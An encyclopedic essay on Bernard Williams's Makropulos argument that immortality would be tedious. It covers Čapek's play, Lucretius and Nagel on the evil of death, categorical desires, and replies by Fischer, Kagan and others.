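# Bernard Williams's Makropulos case and the supposed tedium of immortality

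## Čapek's play and the ancient argument that death is no evil

The Makropulos case is an argument in the philosophy of death about whether it would be good to live for ever. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) presented it in a 1972 lecture and published it the following year in his collection *Problems of the Self*. He held that death is usually an evil for the person who dies, but that a human life without death would be unliveable. Earlier philosophers in the same lecture series had mostly discussed whether people are immortal. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Williams said his subject was instead "what a good thing it is that we are not".

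Williams started from two older works. In Karel Čapek's Czech comedy of 1922, the heroine has lived for more than three centuries and no longer cares about anything. In a Latin poem of the first century BC, Lucretius argued that death is nothing to fear and that a long life is no better than a short one.

### The play

Karel Čapek (1890–1938) was a Czech playwright and journalist with a doctorate in philosophy, known abroad mainly for the robot play *R.U.R.* His *Věc Makropulos*, literally "The Makropulos Thing", opened in Prague in November 1922. It begins in the office of a lawyer, Kolenatý. Two families, Gregor and Prus, have been fighting over an estate for almost a century, since Baron Josef Prus died in 1827 without legitimate children and apparently without a will. A famous opera singer, Emilia Marty, walks in and starts correcting Kolenatý on the facts. She says that the first Gregor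 claimant was the baron's illegitimate son by a singer named Ellian MacGregor, and that there is a will in a certain cupboard in the Prus house. Kolenatý thinks she is making it up until he finds the will where she said.

She wants another paper from the same house, written in Greek, and has no interest in the money. Jaroslav, the present head of the Prus family, will give it to her only if she spends a night with him. She agrees, and he finds her as cold as a corpse. His son Janek, who is infatuated with her, kills himself. When the news arrives, she asks whether she has to tear her hair out every time somebody dies.

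By then the others have noticed that her handwriting matches a hundred-year-old signature, and that her luggage is full of letters to women with the initials E.M. They stage a mock trial in her hotel room, and she tells them the truth. She is Elina Makropulos, from Crete, daughter of the physician to Emperor Rudolf II. The emperor ordered an elixir for three hundred years of youth and made the physician try it first on his sixteen-year-old daughter. She lay unconscious for a week, and her father went to prison as a fraud. Then she woke up, fled with the formula, and has been singing under different names ever since. The Greek paper is the formula, which she once lent to the baron and now needs back because the elixir is wearing off. Williams calls her EM, after the initials.

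While EM sleeps off a drink that Kolenatý has drugged, the others argue about who should have the formula. David Hogan, in *Věc Makropulos and the ownership of immortality* (2026), thinks this debate is one of the best things in the play, though an earlier critic called it boring. Vítek, Kolenatý's clerk, would give the formula to everyone, so that people could spend fifty years as children and students, fifty understanding the world, a hundred working, and a last hundred ruling and teaching. Albert Gregor answers that for most people it would mean three hundred years as a filing clerk. He thinks the formula belongs to EM's descendants, including him. Kolenatý objects that contracts, pensions and marriage all assume a life of ordinary length. Jaroslav Prus wants to breed an aristocracy of ten or twenty thousand strong men. Hauk-Šendorf, an elderly count, finds three hundred years a little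 too much but is sure that anyone would buy ten.

EM comes back and describes what the years have done to her. She is bored and empty in a way that she says no language has a word for. She says a person can go on for a hundred years, perhaps a hundred and thirty, and then the soul dies. She had come to Prague for a second dose but no longer wants it. She offers the parchment to each of the men in turn, and they all decline. Vítek's daughter Kristina, a young singer who was frightened out of her own ambitions by EM's voice, takes it and holds it over a candle. EM laughs and announces the end of immortality.

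The plot may not justify this ending. Alfred Thomas, in *Femme Fatale* (1995), points out that EM spends the whole play hunting for the formula, doing some harm to everyone around her, and that her explanation, that she is afraid of death, is hard to reconcile with her claim to be tired of life. Thomas thinks the play is really about a longing for more life, which Čapek repressed and projected onto a woman. Even without the psychoanalysis, it seems odd that half a dozen people turn down three centuries of youth within a few minutes. But someone can be tired of life and afraid of death at once without contradiction, and many people with ordinary lifespans would recognise the feeling.

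Leoš Janáček turned the play into an opera, first performed in Brno in December 1926. He dropped the debate about the formula and made the heroine die as it burns, a change that San Francisco Opera (2020) calls his most important invention. Williams's retelling, in which she refuses the elixir and dies, has the opera's ending.

Čapek claimed less for the story than some of his readers have. In his preface he traced the idea to the biologist Élie Metchnikoff, who held that old age is a slow self-poisoning of the organism. If so, there might be an antidote. He also denied that the play was a reply to George Bernard Shaw's *Back to Methuselah* (1921), a cycle of five plays that recommends a lifespan of three centuries as the only way for people to become wise enough to manage the modern world. *The Macropulos Secret* (1927), a review of the English edition in The Spectator, likewise states that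 Čapek wrote his play before Shaw's appeared. The two playwrights had reached opposite conclusions about the same number of years, and Čapek did not think anyone could say which of them was right, since "on both sides, unfortunately, actual experience is lacking". He himself thought sixty years was enough, a generous figure at the time. Hogan notes that life expectancy at birth in Czechoslovakia was then about 48, and Čapek, who had a disease of the spine and died at 48, had heard from doctors that he might die early.

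Authors give different ages for EM. Williams says she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years, and *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012), a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, says her father gave her the elixir at 42. Later writers have pointed to versions of the play in which the figures are 337 and 37. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with Čapek's text, where she gives her birth year as 1585, which makes her 337 in 1922. Janáček, who saw the first production, wrote to a friend about "A woman 337 years old", in a letter quoted in the London Symphony Orchestra's *Five reasons to love Janáček's The Makropulos Affair*. The five-year difference does not affect the philosophy, but her age at the first dose might, because Williams writes a good deal about a woman of settled, middle-aged character, and Čapek's Elina was sixteen when she first took the elixir.

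### What kind of long life she has

EM is not strictly immortal. One dose of the elixir keeps her young for three hundred years, after which she can choose to take another or to age and die. The elixir also doesn't protect her from injury. In the second act she shows Albert Gregor her old scars, and in the third a doctored drink knocks her out. According to Hogan, the baron died from taking the elixir himself. Čapek never explains how EM survived three centuries of plague and war, and luck is the only explanation the plot allows.

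Philosophers writing after Williams have distinguished two kinds of immortality. *Medical immortality* is freedom from death by ageing or disease, though a medically immortal person can still drown or be hit by a tram. *True immortality* is being unable to die from any cause. EM has the medical kind, which she can renew every three hundred years.

A medically immortal person can still die in an accident. If her risk of a fatal accident is a fixed *r* each year, her chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *r* is. Her life will therefore be very long but in all likelihood finite, whereas a truly immortal person's life is infinite. A medically immortal person can also end her life if it becomes unbearable, which a truly immortal person cannot do.

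EM herself is confused on this point. She thinks the others are happy because they could die any day, but so could she, and that has been true since 1601. She differs from them in that for three centuries she had no reason to expect death at any particular time. Williams draws a conclusion about endless life from the example of a woman who grew tired in her second century and could stop living. Anyone who uses her case against true immortality has to explain why her life would not improve later. Even as evidence against a life of three hundred years, it is only one fictional case.

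### Lucretius on being dead

EM goes to Prague because she fears death, then gives up what she finds there because she is bored. Both times she assumes that it matters to her whether she dies soon or late. Lucretius thought this was a mistake. His poem *On the Nature of Things* explains the philosophy of Epicurus, the Greek who taught that the soul is made of atoms and disperses when the body dies. In the third book Lucretius applies this teaching to the fear of death, and Williams takes two arguments from that book.

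One of them rests on the fact that the dead experience nothing. Speaks (2006), in *Is immortality desirable?*, a set of course notes on Williams's essay, quotes the central passage. If misery lies in store for a man, Lucretius reasons, "he must himself exist at the time ill is to befall him". Death removes him before any such time arrives. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing can be bad for a person at a time when that person does not exist.
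2. Once someone has died, that person no longer exists.
3. So nothing is bad for a person once he has died, and being dead is not an evil for him.

Lucretius is talking about the state of being dead, so he can allow that dying hurts and that the survivors grieve. He wants to dispel the thought that something dreadful awaits the dead person, and he suspects that people who have this thought are secretly picturing themselves standing beside their own corpse. He adds that it makes no difference to the dead man whether he was ever born.

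Lucretius's other argument is that living longer does not reduce the time we will be dead. Someone who dies at thirty and someone who dies at ninety will both be dead forever. The sixty extra years do not shorten the second person's death, because an endless stretch minus sixty years is still endless. So a long life is no better than a short one, at least for anyone who wanted it in order to spend less time dead. On this view, EM gained nothing from her first dose and would lose nothing by refusing the second.

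The two arguments fit together awkwardly. If being dead is no evil, it hardly matters how long it lasts, so the point about equal lengths of time has force only against someone who still thinks being dead is bad and hopes to put it off. The larger problem is that this point leaves out the years of life. A man of thirty who wants to live to ninety usually wants the sixty extra years of life, not a shorter time being dead.

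Epicurus held that the highest pleasure is to be free of pain and anxiety, and that once a person has reached this state, living longer does not increase it. Someone who believes this can accept that a short life is as good as a long one. Few people accept this, and the view makes it difficult to explain why dying at five is worse than dying at eighty-five, apart from the parents' grief.

Lucretius also comes close to EM's complaint when he imagines Nature scolding a man who does not want to die and whose body has not yet withered with age. She tells him that she has no new pleasures to invent for him, and that everything would be the same even if he outlived all the generations or never died. Williams developed this idea much further than Lucretius did. But he rejected the two main arguments, because he thought that some of a person's desires give them a reason to stay alive.

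### Nagel's answer

Two years before Williams's lecture, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel published a short paper, "Death", challenging the claim that what a person does not experience cannot be bad for that person. In one of his counterexamples, a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back, and he never finds out. Most people would say that something bad has happened to him, although he feels nothing. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal is already bad, rather than betrayal being bad only because discovering it would hurt.

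In another of his cases, which is more like death, an intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. He is well fed and free from care, and he does not mind his condition. Yet people pity the adult he was and might have remained. The misfortune is clear only when one compares what happened to him with what could have happened.

Nagel argues that death is bad because of the life it takes away, even if there is nothing bad about being dead in itself. He notes that nobody thinks Shakespeare worse off than Proust for having been dead three centuries longer. This also answers Lucretius's argument about time, which counts the years people spend dead instead of the years of life they lose. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and both will be dead for ever, but Keats's loss was greater because he missed many years that Tolstoy had.

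A follower of Epicurus can still reply that the betrayed man and the injured man are both alive, so their misfortunes happen to someone who exists. It is reasonable to ask when the dead man suffers his, since he has lost nothing while he lives and no longer exists afterwards. Nagel responds that some misfortunes do not happen at a particular moment, and that the loss belongs to the person who was alive and could have lived longer. Philosophers still disagree about the timing, but the comparison between Keats and Tolstoy does not depend on settling it, and is much easier to believe than the claim that Keats lost nothing.

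On Nagel's account, however, death takes something good from a person only if the life that would have followed would have been good. When only a few weeks of agony remain, an earlier death may be no loss. Nagel considered such cases exceptions, because he thought that being alive and having experiences is itself worth a good deal, even when things go fairly badly. Accordingly, he wrote that if the normal span were a thousand years, death at eighty would be a tragedy, and that if there is no limit to the amount of life that it would be good to have, then perhaps a bad end awaits everyone.

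So Keats would have done better to live as long as Tolstoy, and by the same reasoning Tolstoy would have done better to live to 150, provided he was still glad to be alive. This reasoning has no upper limit, which raises the question of whether endless life would be best of all. But EM could have had another three hundred years, in good health and with a perfect voice, and she did not want them.

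## Williams's argument of 1972 and 1973

Nagel thought being alive is worth a good deal in itself, which makes it hard to see how anyone could have had enough of it. Williams also held that death is usually an evil, but he traced the evil to certain desires, which a person can lose while still alive. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, divides Williams's essay into two steps. Williams first uses these desires to answer Lucretius, and then argues that they give nobody a reason to live for ever.

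### Conditional and categorical desires

Someone who wants something has, to that extent, a reason to resist whatever would stop her from getting it. Death would stop her from getting most of what she wants. Williams concludes that she has a reason to avoid death and to regard it as an evil, even though she will not be there to feel disappointed.

A follower of Lucretius could answer that every desire has the unspoken condition "if I am alive". On this view, a man who wants relief from pain tomorrow wants it only if he is alive then, so he is no worse off if he dies in the night without getting it. Williams agrees that many desires are like this, and calls them *conditional*. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to live that long. Williams mentions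 old people who desperately want certain things and would still much rather be dead.

He then describes a person who is rationally considering suicide. She looks at what lies ahead, some of it bad, and decides to go on living. Some desire must have led her to that decision, and it cannot be one she has only on the assumption that she will be alive, because she was deciding whether to stay alive. Williams calls such a desire *categorical*. Typical examples are wanting to finish a novel or to see one's children grow up. Most people never consider suicide, and Williams thinks this is because they have plenty of categorical desires.

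Williams doubts that the bare wish to stay alive could by itself give someone who is seriously asking whether to go on a reason to do so. He thinks that wish then needs support from a desire for something else. A person's reason for living does not usually depend on one great ambition. In a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality", he wrote of a "nexus of projects", and said that life would lose its meaning only if all or most of them were lost.

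The definition requires that the desire not assume the person will be alive, and that it give him a reason to live longer. A desire can have the first feature without the second. A dying father may want his daughter to be happy after his death, but if she will be just as happy without him, this desire gives him no reason to live longer. Williams needs desires that a person must be alive to satisfy, or at least help satisfy. There are enough of these to answer Lucretius, since a novelist who dies halfway through her book has lost something she had reason to want.

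But this answer makes the evil of death depend on what a person still wants. Someone with no categorical desires left would have no reason of this kind to avoid dying, however healthy she was.

### From a longer life to an endless one

If categorical desires make death an evil, they make it an evil at eighty as well as at thirty, for anyone who still has them. So it seems always better to go on living, and therefore better to live forever. Williams says that anyone who rejects Lucretius appears committed to wanting immortality.

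Williams answers the obvious reply, that bodies wear out and death eventually becomes welcome, by treating ageing as an accident that someone might escape. EM escaped it and still had enough of life. He allows that other accidents of her situation or psychology might explain this, then tries to show that they do not. *The Makropulos case* opens with the claim that immortality would be intolerable, and that this follows "from facts about human desire and happiness and what a human life is".

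Williams borrows Aristotle's remark against Plato that a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day. Likewise, a life would not be better merely because it was eternal. Williams accepts the comparison only in part, since he has already granted the common-sense point that more days can bring more than one day can.

### The two conditions

Williams says that an endless life must meet two conditions to give people what they hope for when they want not to die. The first is that "it should clearly be me who lives for ever". The second is that the future life must be suitably related to "those aims which I now have in wanting to survive at all". The American philosopher John Martin Fischer later named these the *identity condition* and the *attractiveness condition*, and most writers have adopted his terms.

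Williams's argument depends mainly on the attractiveness condition. He takes bodily continuity to be at least sufficient for someone to remain the same person, and a body can persist through almost any change of personality. In *Immortal Curiosity*, Tanyi and Karlander (2013) point out that his argument would be weak if it relied on identity alone, because a critic could adopt a theory on which memory or the body keeps a person the same while her interests change completely.

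In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin instead takes Williams to hold that a present and a future person must share some categorical desires to be the same person. Mitchell-Yellin sees that this reading has an awkward result. If EM has lost all her categorical desires, she is no longer the woman who took the elixir, which means that woman never became bored. This is a good reason to prefer the other reading, and Williams himself separates the question of whether a future person will be me from the question of whether I can look forward to being him.

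Williams admits that "adequately related", his phrase for the attractiveness condition, is vague. It can hardly mean that my present desires must last for ever, since few people want anything that would take infinitely long to get. Altshuler suggests that the future life must keep drawing on projects connected with my present ones in a foreseeable way. Tanyi and Karlander make this more precise with Williams's later theory of reasons, which says that a person has reason to do only what she could reach by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. Saul could not have reasoned his way to becoming Paul on the road to Damascus, so on their account Paul's life would not have given Saul a reason to go on living.

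### Fixed or changing character

EM clearly meets the identity condition. Her troubles begin with her character, by which Williams means roughly the pattern of her categorical desires. Over three hundred years she has gained many memories and adapted her manner to the times, but he thinks she has remained much the same sort of person. She is bored because "everything that could happen and make sense to one particular human being" of her age has already happened to her.

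Williams asks what Elina Makropulos's centuries of life can have been like. If the same kinds of events kept recurring, it is strange that she put up with them, and her love affairs, for instance, must have come to follow a course that could not surprise her and that she could not escape. If her experiences were very varied, one has to explain how her character stayed the same for so long. The only explanation Williams can think of is that the experiences did not really affect her. Either way, she ends up cold and withdrawn, as she is in the play.

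A person who does let her experiences change her will not get bored in this way, because she will keep acquiring new things to want. But if this goes on long enough, she will have a different character with different desires, and Williams asks how she could want that life now. She cannot judge it by her present desires because, as Tanyi and Karlander explain, those will be gone by the time it arrives. If she puts her present desires aside, she has nothing left by which to judge it as a life for her.

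This is convincing for a complete and sudden change, but characters usually change by degrees. Tanyi and Karlander imagine an immortal who decides at intervals whether to continue, as EM could, and whose interests have shifted a little each time. She might always find something to look forward to. They defend Williams with another of his later ideas, that there are things a person finds she cannot do, and that these incapacities are part of her character. If so, she cannot change without limit. They concede that nobody knows how rigid these limits are, and an immortal would have a long time to wear them down.

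EM also lived among people who aged and died, and she had to hide what she was. In the play, Vítek wanted to give the formula to everyone, which would have ended her isolation, but Williams thinks she would still have been bored. He says a world full of people like her would be a world of Bourbons, after the French royal family who were said to have learned nothing and forgotten nothing, and it is not clear that much would ever happen in it. This follows if everyone else has also stopped changing. But most people are surprised mainly by other people, and Williams does not explain why two immortals could not go on surprising each other.

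Williams concludes that EM's particular nature hardly matters: "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all". He says "almost" to allow for someone who is already as cold at the start as EM is at the end. Such a person might bear an endless life quite well, but has few categorical desires and so little reason to want it. Williams thinks this example will not console people who want to live longer because they want to live more.

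### Other kinds of survival

A series of separate lives might avoid the difficulty EM met in stretching out one life. Williams says that most actual beliefs in reincarnation fail the identity condition, because they offer no way to tell a rebirth from the birth of somebody new. He then assumes this problem is solved, perhaps by some continuity of the body, and asks whether a person could hope for such a series. If each life seems to her like the only one, the later lives give her no comfort.

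If she learns about a later life, she might fear its pains. But pain is unpleasant whatever one's character, so she can fear it while identifying very little with the person who will suffer it. To want the later life, she would also have to be able to find it appealing or depressing in other ways, and her present tastes will have vanished by then. Williams still admits that this is the only alternative that would attract him if it made sense, because at any point in it one would at least be living an actual life.

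Williams objects more strongly to a model in which the immortal lives many very different lives and remembers them all. He names it after Teiresias, the seer in Greek myth who was a man, then a woman, then a man again. Williams argues that having a character involves wanting some kinds of experience rather than others, and that experiences shape character in turn. Someone who had lived as everything would have no particular character, and would be, in his words, "not, eventually, a person but a phenomenon". Yet ordinary people remember being children, with a child's interests, and still have a character. Williams must think that the differences become too great at some point, but he does not say where.

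Many believers expected a life after death and never hoped to go on living in this world. The afterlife might be so unlike this life that we can learn nothing about it from EM's experience. Williams replies that people can picture heaven only on the model of some familiar activity or satisfaction that never flags. He doubts that anyone can describe one that would not bore a person who arrived with the tastes and impatience of an earthly life.

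### Boredom

Williams describes boredom as "almost perceptual in character", a response to "the poverty of one's relation to the environment". Heaven therefore could not remove it without loss, as it could an unpleasant side effect. Removing the feeling alone would be like curing a man's worry about a fire by taking away his sense of smell, which would leave him calmer but less able to understand his situation.

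This boredom comes from the poverty of a person's relation to her surroundings, so the surroundings themselves need not be dull. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, explains that a person can be bored in this sense among any number of worthwhile activities if she can no longer bring herself to care about them. Gorman adds that this boredom is a conscious person's reaction to having nothing left to care about. One commentator had proposed that it is simply the lack of categorical desires, but Gorman points out that a sleeping beauty who never wakes long enough to form any would lack them without being bored.

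Perceptions can be mistaken, though. Williams says that boredom, like contentment, can show that someone has failed to notice or appreciate enough. Most ordinary boredom passes, which suggests that there was still something worth doing. EM says that nothing is left for her. She may be right, or she may be like a depressed person to whom everything looks pointless for a time.

Williams sets a demanding standard: "Nothing less will do for eternity than something that makes boredom unthinkable." Beglin compares this with the way a person might call murder unthinkable, meaning that it is not a real possibility for her rather than that it is logically impossible. Fischer has objected that nobody asks this of an ordinary life, which contains plenty of boredom. Part of Williams's reason is that ordinary boredom can serve a purpose, as when a bored sentry stays at his post because the campaign needs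 him. Someone bored for eternity would have to ask what purpose the boredom served.

### Endless enquiry and Spinoza

Williams doubts that intellectual enquiry could meet this standard, though some philosophers have thought it could because it seems to have no end and a person can lose herself in it. If she completely lost herself in it at every moment, he doubts that anything of her would be left to enjoy the eternity she was promised. He also thinks that enquiry satisfies people partly because it fits the rest of their lives and characters. A mathematician who loves mathematics now might not find it liberating if she could neither do nor imagine doing anything else.

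Williams argues here against Baruch Spinoza, who held in the seventeenth century that people are most free, and most fully themselves, when they think rationally. He relies on the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire's account of Spinoza, in which each thought explains the next when someone reasons well, so outside causes have the least influence on her mind. Williams objects that this does not explain why she keeps reasoning, which takes some drive that is not part of the reasoning.

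Williams's main objection to the Spinozist is about freedom. People who want to be free of outside influences do not normally count their own past, character and desires among them. They want to develop their character, but the Spinozist offers to free them from it. An eternity of pure thought would then contain nothing that belonged to one thinker rather than another. Williams says that a consistent Spinozist can hope only that the thinking continues, and it need not matter to him who does it. That does not satisfy someone who wants to go on living herself. The objection is less damaging to a scientist who expects to remain curious for a very long time, because she can keep her character and take breaks.

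### Too early or too late

Williams ends with the Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno, who wrote that even as a child he found nothingness more horrible than hell. Williams cannot understand preferring endless torment to death, but he thinks Unamuno was right that people do not want to live merely for pleasant experiences. A categorical desire can keep someone wanting to live despite years of misery.

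For Williams, death comes too early while a person still has categorical desires, and too late if she outlives them. He held that an endless life would certainly outlast these desires, and that a person who remained herself would eventually have had too much of herself. *Williams on immortality*, a set of Pomona College course notes, describes the ideal as running out of categorical desires just as one's life runs out, and says that most of us run out of one or the other too soon. Williams thought that a few lucky people die shortly before things go wrong, and that technical progress might make this luck rarer. He closes by deliberately mistranslating a Latin phrase for a well-timed death as "lucky in having the chance to die".

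### The argument in seven steps

The essay is compressed, and readers have reconstructed its argument in several ways. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set it out roughly as follows. The note after each step gives its support.

1. Every categorical desire is exhaustible: given enough time, a person will either satisfy it or lose interest in it. *Premise, resting mainly on EM's example.*
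2. If so, then for anything a person categorically desires, there will come a time when she no longer wishes to pursue it. *Premise, true by the meaning of "exhaustible".*
3. So there will come such a time for each thing she categorically desires. *From 1 and 2.*
4. If 3 is true and she goes on living, she will eventually either (a) become intolerably bored or (b) develop new, different categorical desires. *Premise, argued for from the account of boredom.*
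5. So if she goes on living, (a) or (b) will eventually happen. *From 3 and 4.*
6. If (a) or (b) will happen at some time, she has no reason now to live beyond that time. *Premise, argued for from the role of categorical desires in (a) and the attractiveness condition in (b).*
7. So she has no reason now to live beyond that time. *From 5 and 6.*

Premise 1 is the least secure. Gorman says that Williams "seems to just assert" it. Williams does suggest that a person with a fixed character finds only so many kinds of thing worthwhile, but he gives no reason to think that each of them must run out, and the story of one fictional singer cannot show that every desire does. Gorman offers a version of the argument in which the world may contain infinitely many pursuits, but each person's character allows her to take a real interest in only a finite number. If each of these lasts a finite time, so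 do all of them together. This version still needs premise 1, and it adds a claim about human psychology for which EM is again the main evidence.

Premise 4 is easier to accept. Suppose that someone has finitely many categorical desires and that each eventually ends. After the last one ends, she must have new ones or none at all. But "new" here means only that she did not have them at the start. A singer who takes up composing at 140, because of what a century of singing taught her, has a new desire in this sense. Williams's argument against a changed character was about lives with no psychological connection between them, and premise 6 is plausible only if the new desires are similarly unconnected to her earlier life.

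Pereira and Timmerman support premise 6 with a case from the American philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, which she can expect to be happy, but it would change her personality so much that she would hate the sports she now likes and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Hesitation is understandable, but premise 6 requires that she have no reason at all to accept. Many people would surely see sixty happy years as some reason, even if they refused.

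The conclusion is also weaker than Williams's opening claim that immortality would be intolerable. If (b) happens, the later person may enjoy her life very much. Williams argues only that her earlier self had no reason to want that life.

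## Replies on desire, boredom and character, 1994 to 2017

Williams thought that an immortal would either keep the same character and get bored, or change so much that she has no reason now to want that later life. Fischer rejected both halves of this dilemma in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994; Polish translation 2016). Much of the later debate is about whether Fischer's examples work.

### A life of many activities

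Williams doubted that a person who lost herself completely in intellectual work would still be there to enjoy eternity. Fischer answers that to lose oneself in an activity is only to stop thinking about oneself. A mathematician absorbed in a proof is thinking about numbers, but the thoughts are still hers, and she can look forward to having more of them. This reply seems right about ordinary absorption, but it is less effective against Williams's remarks on Spinoza, because there he imagined a thinker who had also shed her past and her character.

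Williams also challenged his opponents to describe a state or activity that would never become dull, and Fischer sees no reason to limit the answer to one. An immortal could have friends and a family, do some science, play music and eat well. Any of these might become unbearable if she did nothing else, but the same is true of mortals. In The Philosophers' Magazine he compares varying one's activities to a farmer rotating crops, an image he takes from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard.

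A good activity also doesn't have to be interesting at every moment. A gardener who calls gardening endlessly fascinating means that it reliably interests her, or that it is full of interesting moments, not that she could do it for ever without a dull minute. Fischer doubts that an endless life needs an activity that is never dull.

Hunter Steele anticipated Fischer's complaint that nobody expects an ordinary life to exclude boredom. In 1976 he argued that people object to boredom only when it takes up more than a certain proportion of their time, and that a reasonably happy man would eagerly accept an eternity with the same proportion of boredom he was used to. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and boredom*, quotes this argument but thinks Williams was worried about endless boredom rather than dull spells.

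That is a fair reading of Williams, but he still has to show that unending boredom is inevitable. Belshaw (2015), in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination*, adds that the mere possibility of such boredom should not deter anyone from taking the elixir if it comes with an antidote. Someone who could never die would have good reason to demand a guarantee against boredom, but EM could refuse the next dose. Gorman has since defended a stricter standard for endless lives.

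### Self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures

If every pleasure eventually wore out, variety would only postpone boredom. Fischer agrees that some do. He calls a pleasure *self-exhausting* if a person does not want it again after having it once or a few times. Some of these pleasures disappoint, but others satisfy completely. He imagines someone with a fear of heights who climbs Mount Whitney to prove she can overcome it. She is proud and deeply happy at the top, and has no wish to climb that mountain or any other again. Many competitive ambitions are similar, since people who have won a prize often feel no need to win it again.

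A *repeatable* pleasure also satisfies fully, but a person wants it again after an interval. Fischer mentions sex, good food, music and painting, and allows that different people will find different pleasures repeatable. He does not try to explain what makes a pleasure repeatable, but he insists on the interval because even lobster thermidor would become tiresome if eaten three times a day.

Fischer's longest example is a story he heard about André, an airline passenger who had grown up in Hungary and loved goose liver. André's relatives used to save a week's wages to serve it when he visited. Once, in a small Swiss town, he found it so well cooked that he asked to meet the chef, a master who, it turned out, had made it for him years before. André stayed three extra days and ordered it every evening. Fischer says he would not have used the story had he known how farmers produce goose liver.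 His own equivalent is Bach's second partita for solo violin, and he sees no reason why it should stop pleasing him in an endless life.

The story is weak evidence for an endless life. André found good goose liver only occasionally, so it is no surprise that he enjoyed it each time. Someone who ate it once a month would eat it 3,600 times in three hundred years. Belshaw thinks many who reply to Williams do not take such lengths of time seriously. A person may be unable to imagine tiring of ice cream, but she also cannot imagine living for a million years, so her failure of imagination does not show much. EM, though fictional, had music, Fischer's own favourite example, and after three centuries she no longer cared whether she sang.

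It also matters whether a repeatable pleasure is worth living for. Corliss Lamont, an earlier critic of the view that repetition must be boring, said he still loved water after more than sixty years of drinking it. Belshaw doubts that this pleasure contributes much to a meaningful life. The desire for water is also usually conditional rather than categorical.

Fischer makes the stronger claim his argument needs, that some repeatable pleasures can support categorical desires, and adds that religious experience could do the same for people who have it. The claim is plausible for at least some people who listen to Bach. Someone might well choose to live another year partly to hear a Bach partita again, and Williams does not show that this desire must fade.

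### Kagan and the library

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in his book *Death* (2012) that even new things would stop being interesting. In a passage that Pereira and Timmerman quote, he imagines someone who has visited all the great museums in the galaxy and seen billions of incredible works. The works she has not yet seen are "not new in a way that can still engage you afresh". Pereira and Timmerman generalize this into the principle that, for any desire, there is some number of times after which satisfying it again has no value.

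The strength of this point depends on how fast a pleasure fades and whether it recovers. In the following invented example, an immortal enjoys one favourite pleasure each year, and the first time is worth 10 units.

| How the pleasure behaves | Value of the 300th occasion | Total after 300 years | Total if she never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves each time | almost nothing | just under 20 | never more than 20 |
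| It recovers fully each year | 10 | 3,000 | grows without limit |
| It is worth 10/*n* on the *n*th occasion | about 0.03 | about 63 | grows without limit, but more and more slowly |

The pleasure that halves each year yields 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which totals 19.98 after ten years, so the rest of eternity adds almost nothing. The pleasure worth 10/*n* in year *n* also fades, but its total grows without limit, though very slowly. It reaches 63 units after three centuries and would take about 160,000 years to reach twice that.

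If each further year of life also brings her 0.1 units of trouble, then after the hundredth year the pleasure worth 10/*n* no longer outweighs that trouble, even though its total would keep rising for ever. Someone deciding whether to live another year will consider what that year offers, so only the pleasure that recovers keeps giving her a reason to continue. Fischer thinks that some real pleasures recover in this way if people space them sensibly, but Kagan thinks that none would over a long enough time.

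Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin answered Kagan in 2014 by comparing an immortal's projects to the books in a growing library. By the time a reader had finished every existing novel, they argued, people would have written more. They thought that people who expect the projects to run out are picturing a library with a fixed stock of books. Fischer repeated the comparison in *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (Big Questions Online, 2014) and added that a reader can bring new perspectives to old books.

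Kagan agrees that there would be new pictures but says that the viewer would no longer respond to them, so pointing to new books does not answer him. The remark about new perspectives is a better reply, because someone who has changed since she last read a novel may respond to it differently. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also point out that it would be absurd to say that after a certain number of close friendships, another could add nothing to a person's life. Pereira and Timmerman agree, and ask what could possibly determine the rate at which satisfying a desire loses its value. But people who have lost many friends sometimes stop wanting new ones, and EM apparently did.

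Other philosophers have proposed projects that nobody could complete. Neil Levy suggested the pursuit of truth and justice. Adam Buben, drawing on Kierkegaard, suggested self-development, since a person always has another fault to correct. These examples show that some desires have no natural end, but a person can still lose interest in a task she will never finish.

### Lasting boredom

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call EM's condition *content-boredom*, which means having no categorical desires left. They distinguish it from motivation-boredom, in which a person still cares about things but lacks the drive to act. Repetition causes some boredom, but perhaps not EM's kind.

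Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances such as a dull lecture, from habitual boredom, which a person carries from one situation to another. EM's boredom is habitual. They use a psychological account of what causes boredom to argue that Williams has not shown that an immortal with unchanging categorical desires must end up like her. Everyday observation gives them some support, since some people are bored with everything at thirty, when they have repeated very little, and others are cheerful at ninety after a lifetime of routine. But psychologists have studied only people with ordinary lifespans, so we cannot tell from their evidence what a thousand years of routine would do.

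In 2005 Jeremy Wisnewski accepted that an immortal's categorical desires might all run out, but argued that they could come back. In his example, he wants to become the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. He succeeds after almost a million years of practice and is then bored for a few hundred years, until someone invents a new instrument and the desire revives.

Burley objects that this immortal would have little to be proud of, because unlimited time to practise is too large an advantage. A basketball player an inch taller than his rivals can still be pleased to be the top scorer, but Gulliver could take little satisfaction in outwalking Lilliputian runners who had trained for years. The objection applies only to the wish to be best, and Burley grants that mastering an instrument can be satisfying for its own sake.

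The centuries of boredom are a bigger problem for Wisnewski, because an immortal who was free to die and had nothing left to live for would probably not wait that long for someone to invent an instrument. In a later article, Burley complains that the arguments on both sides rest on "little more than fantasizing". The complaint seems fair here, since the argument depends on how a million-year-old musician would feel about a new instrument.

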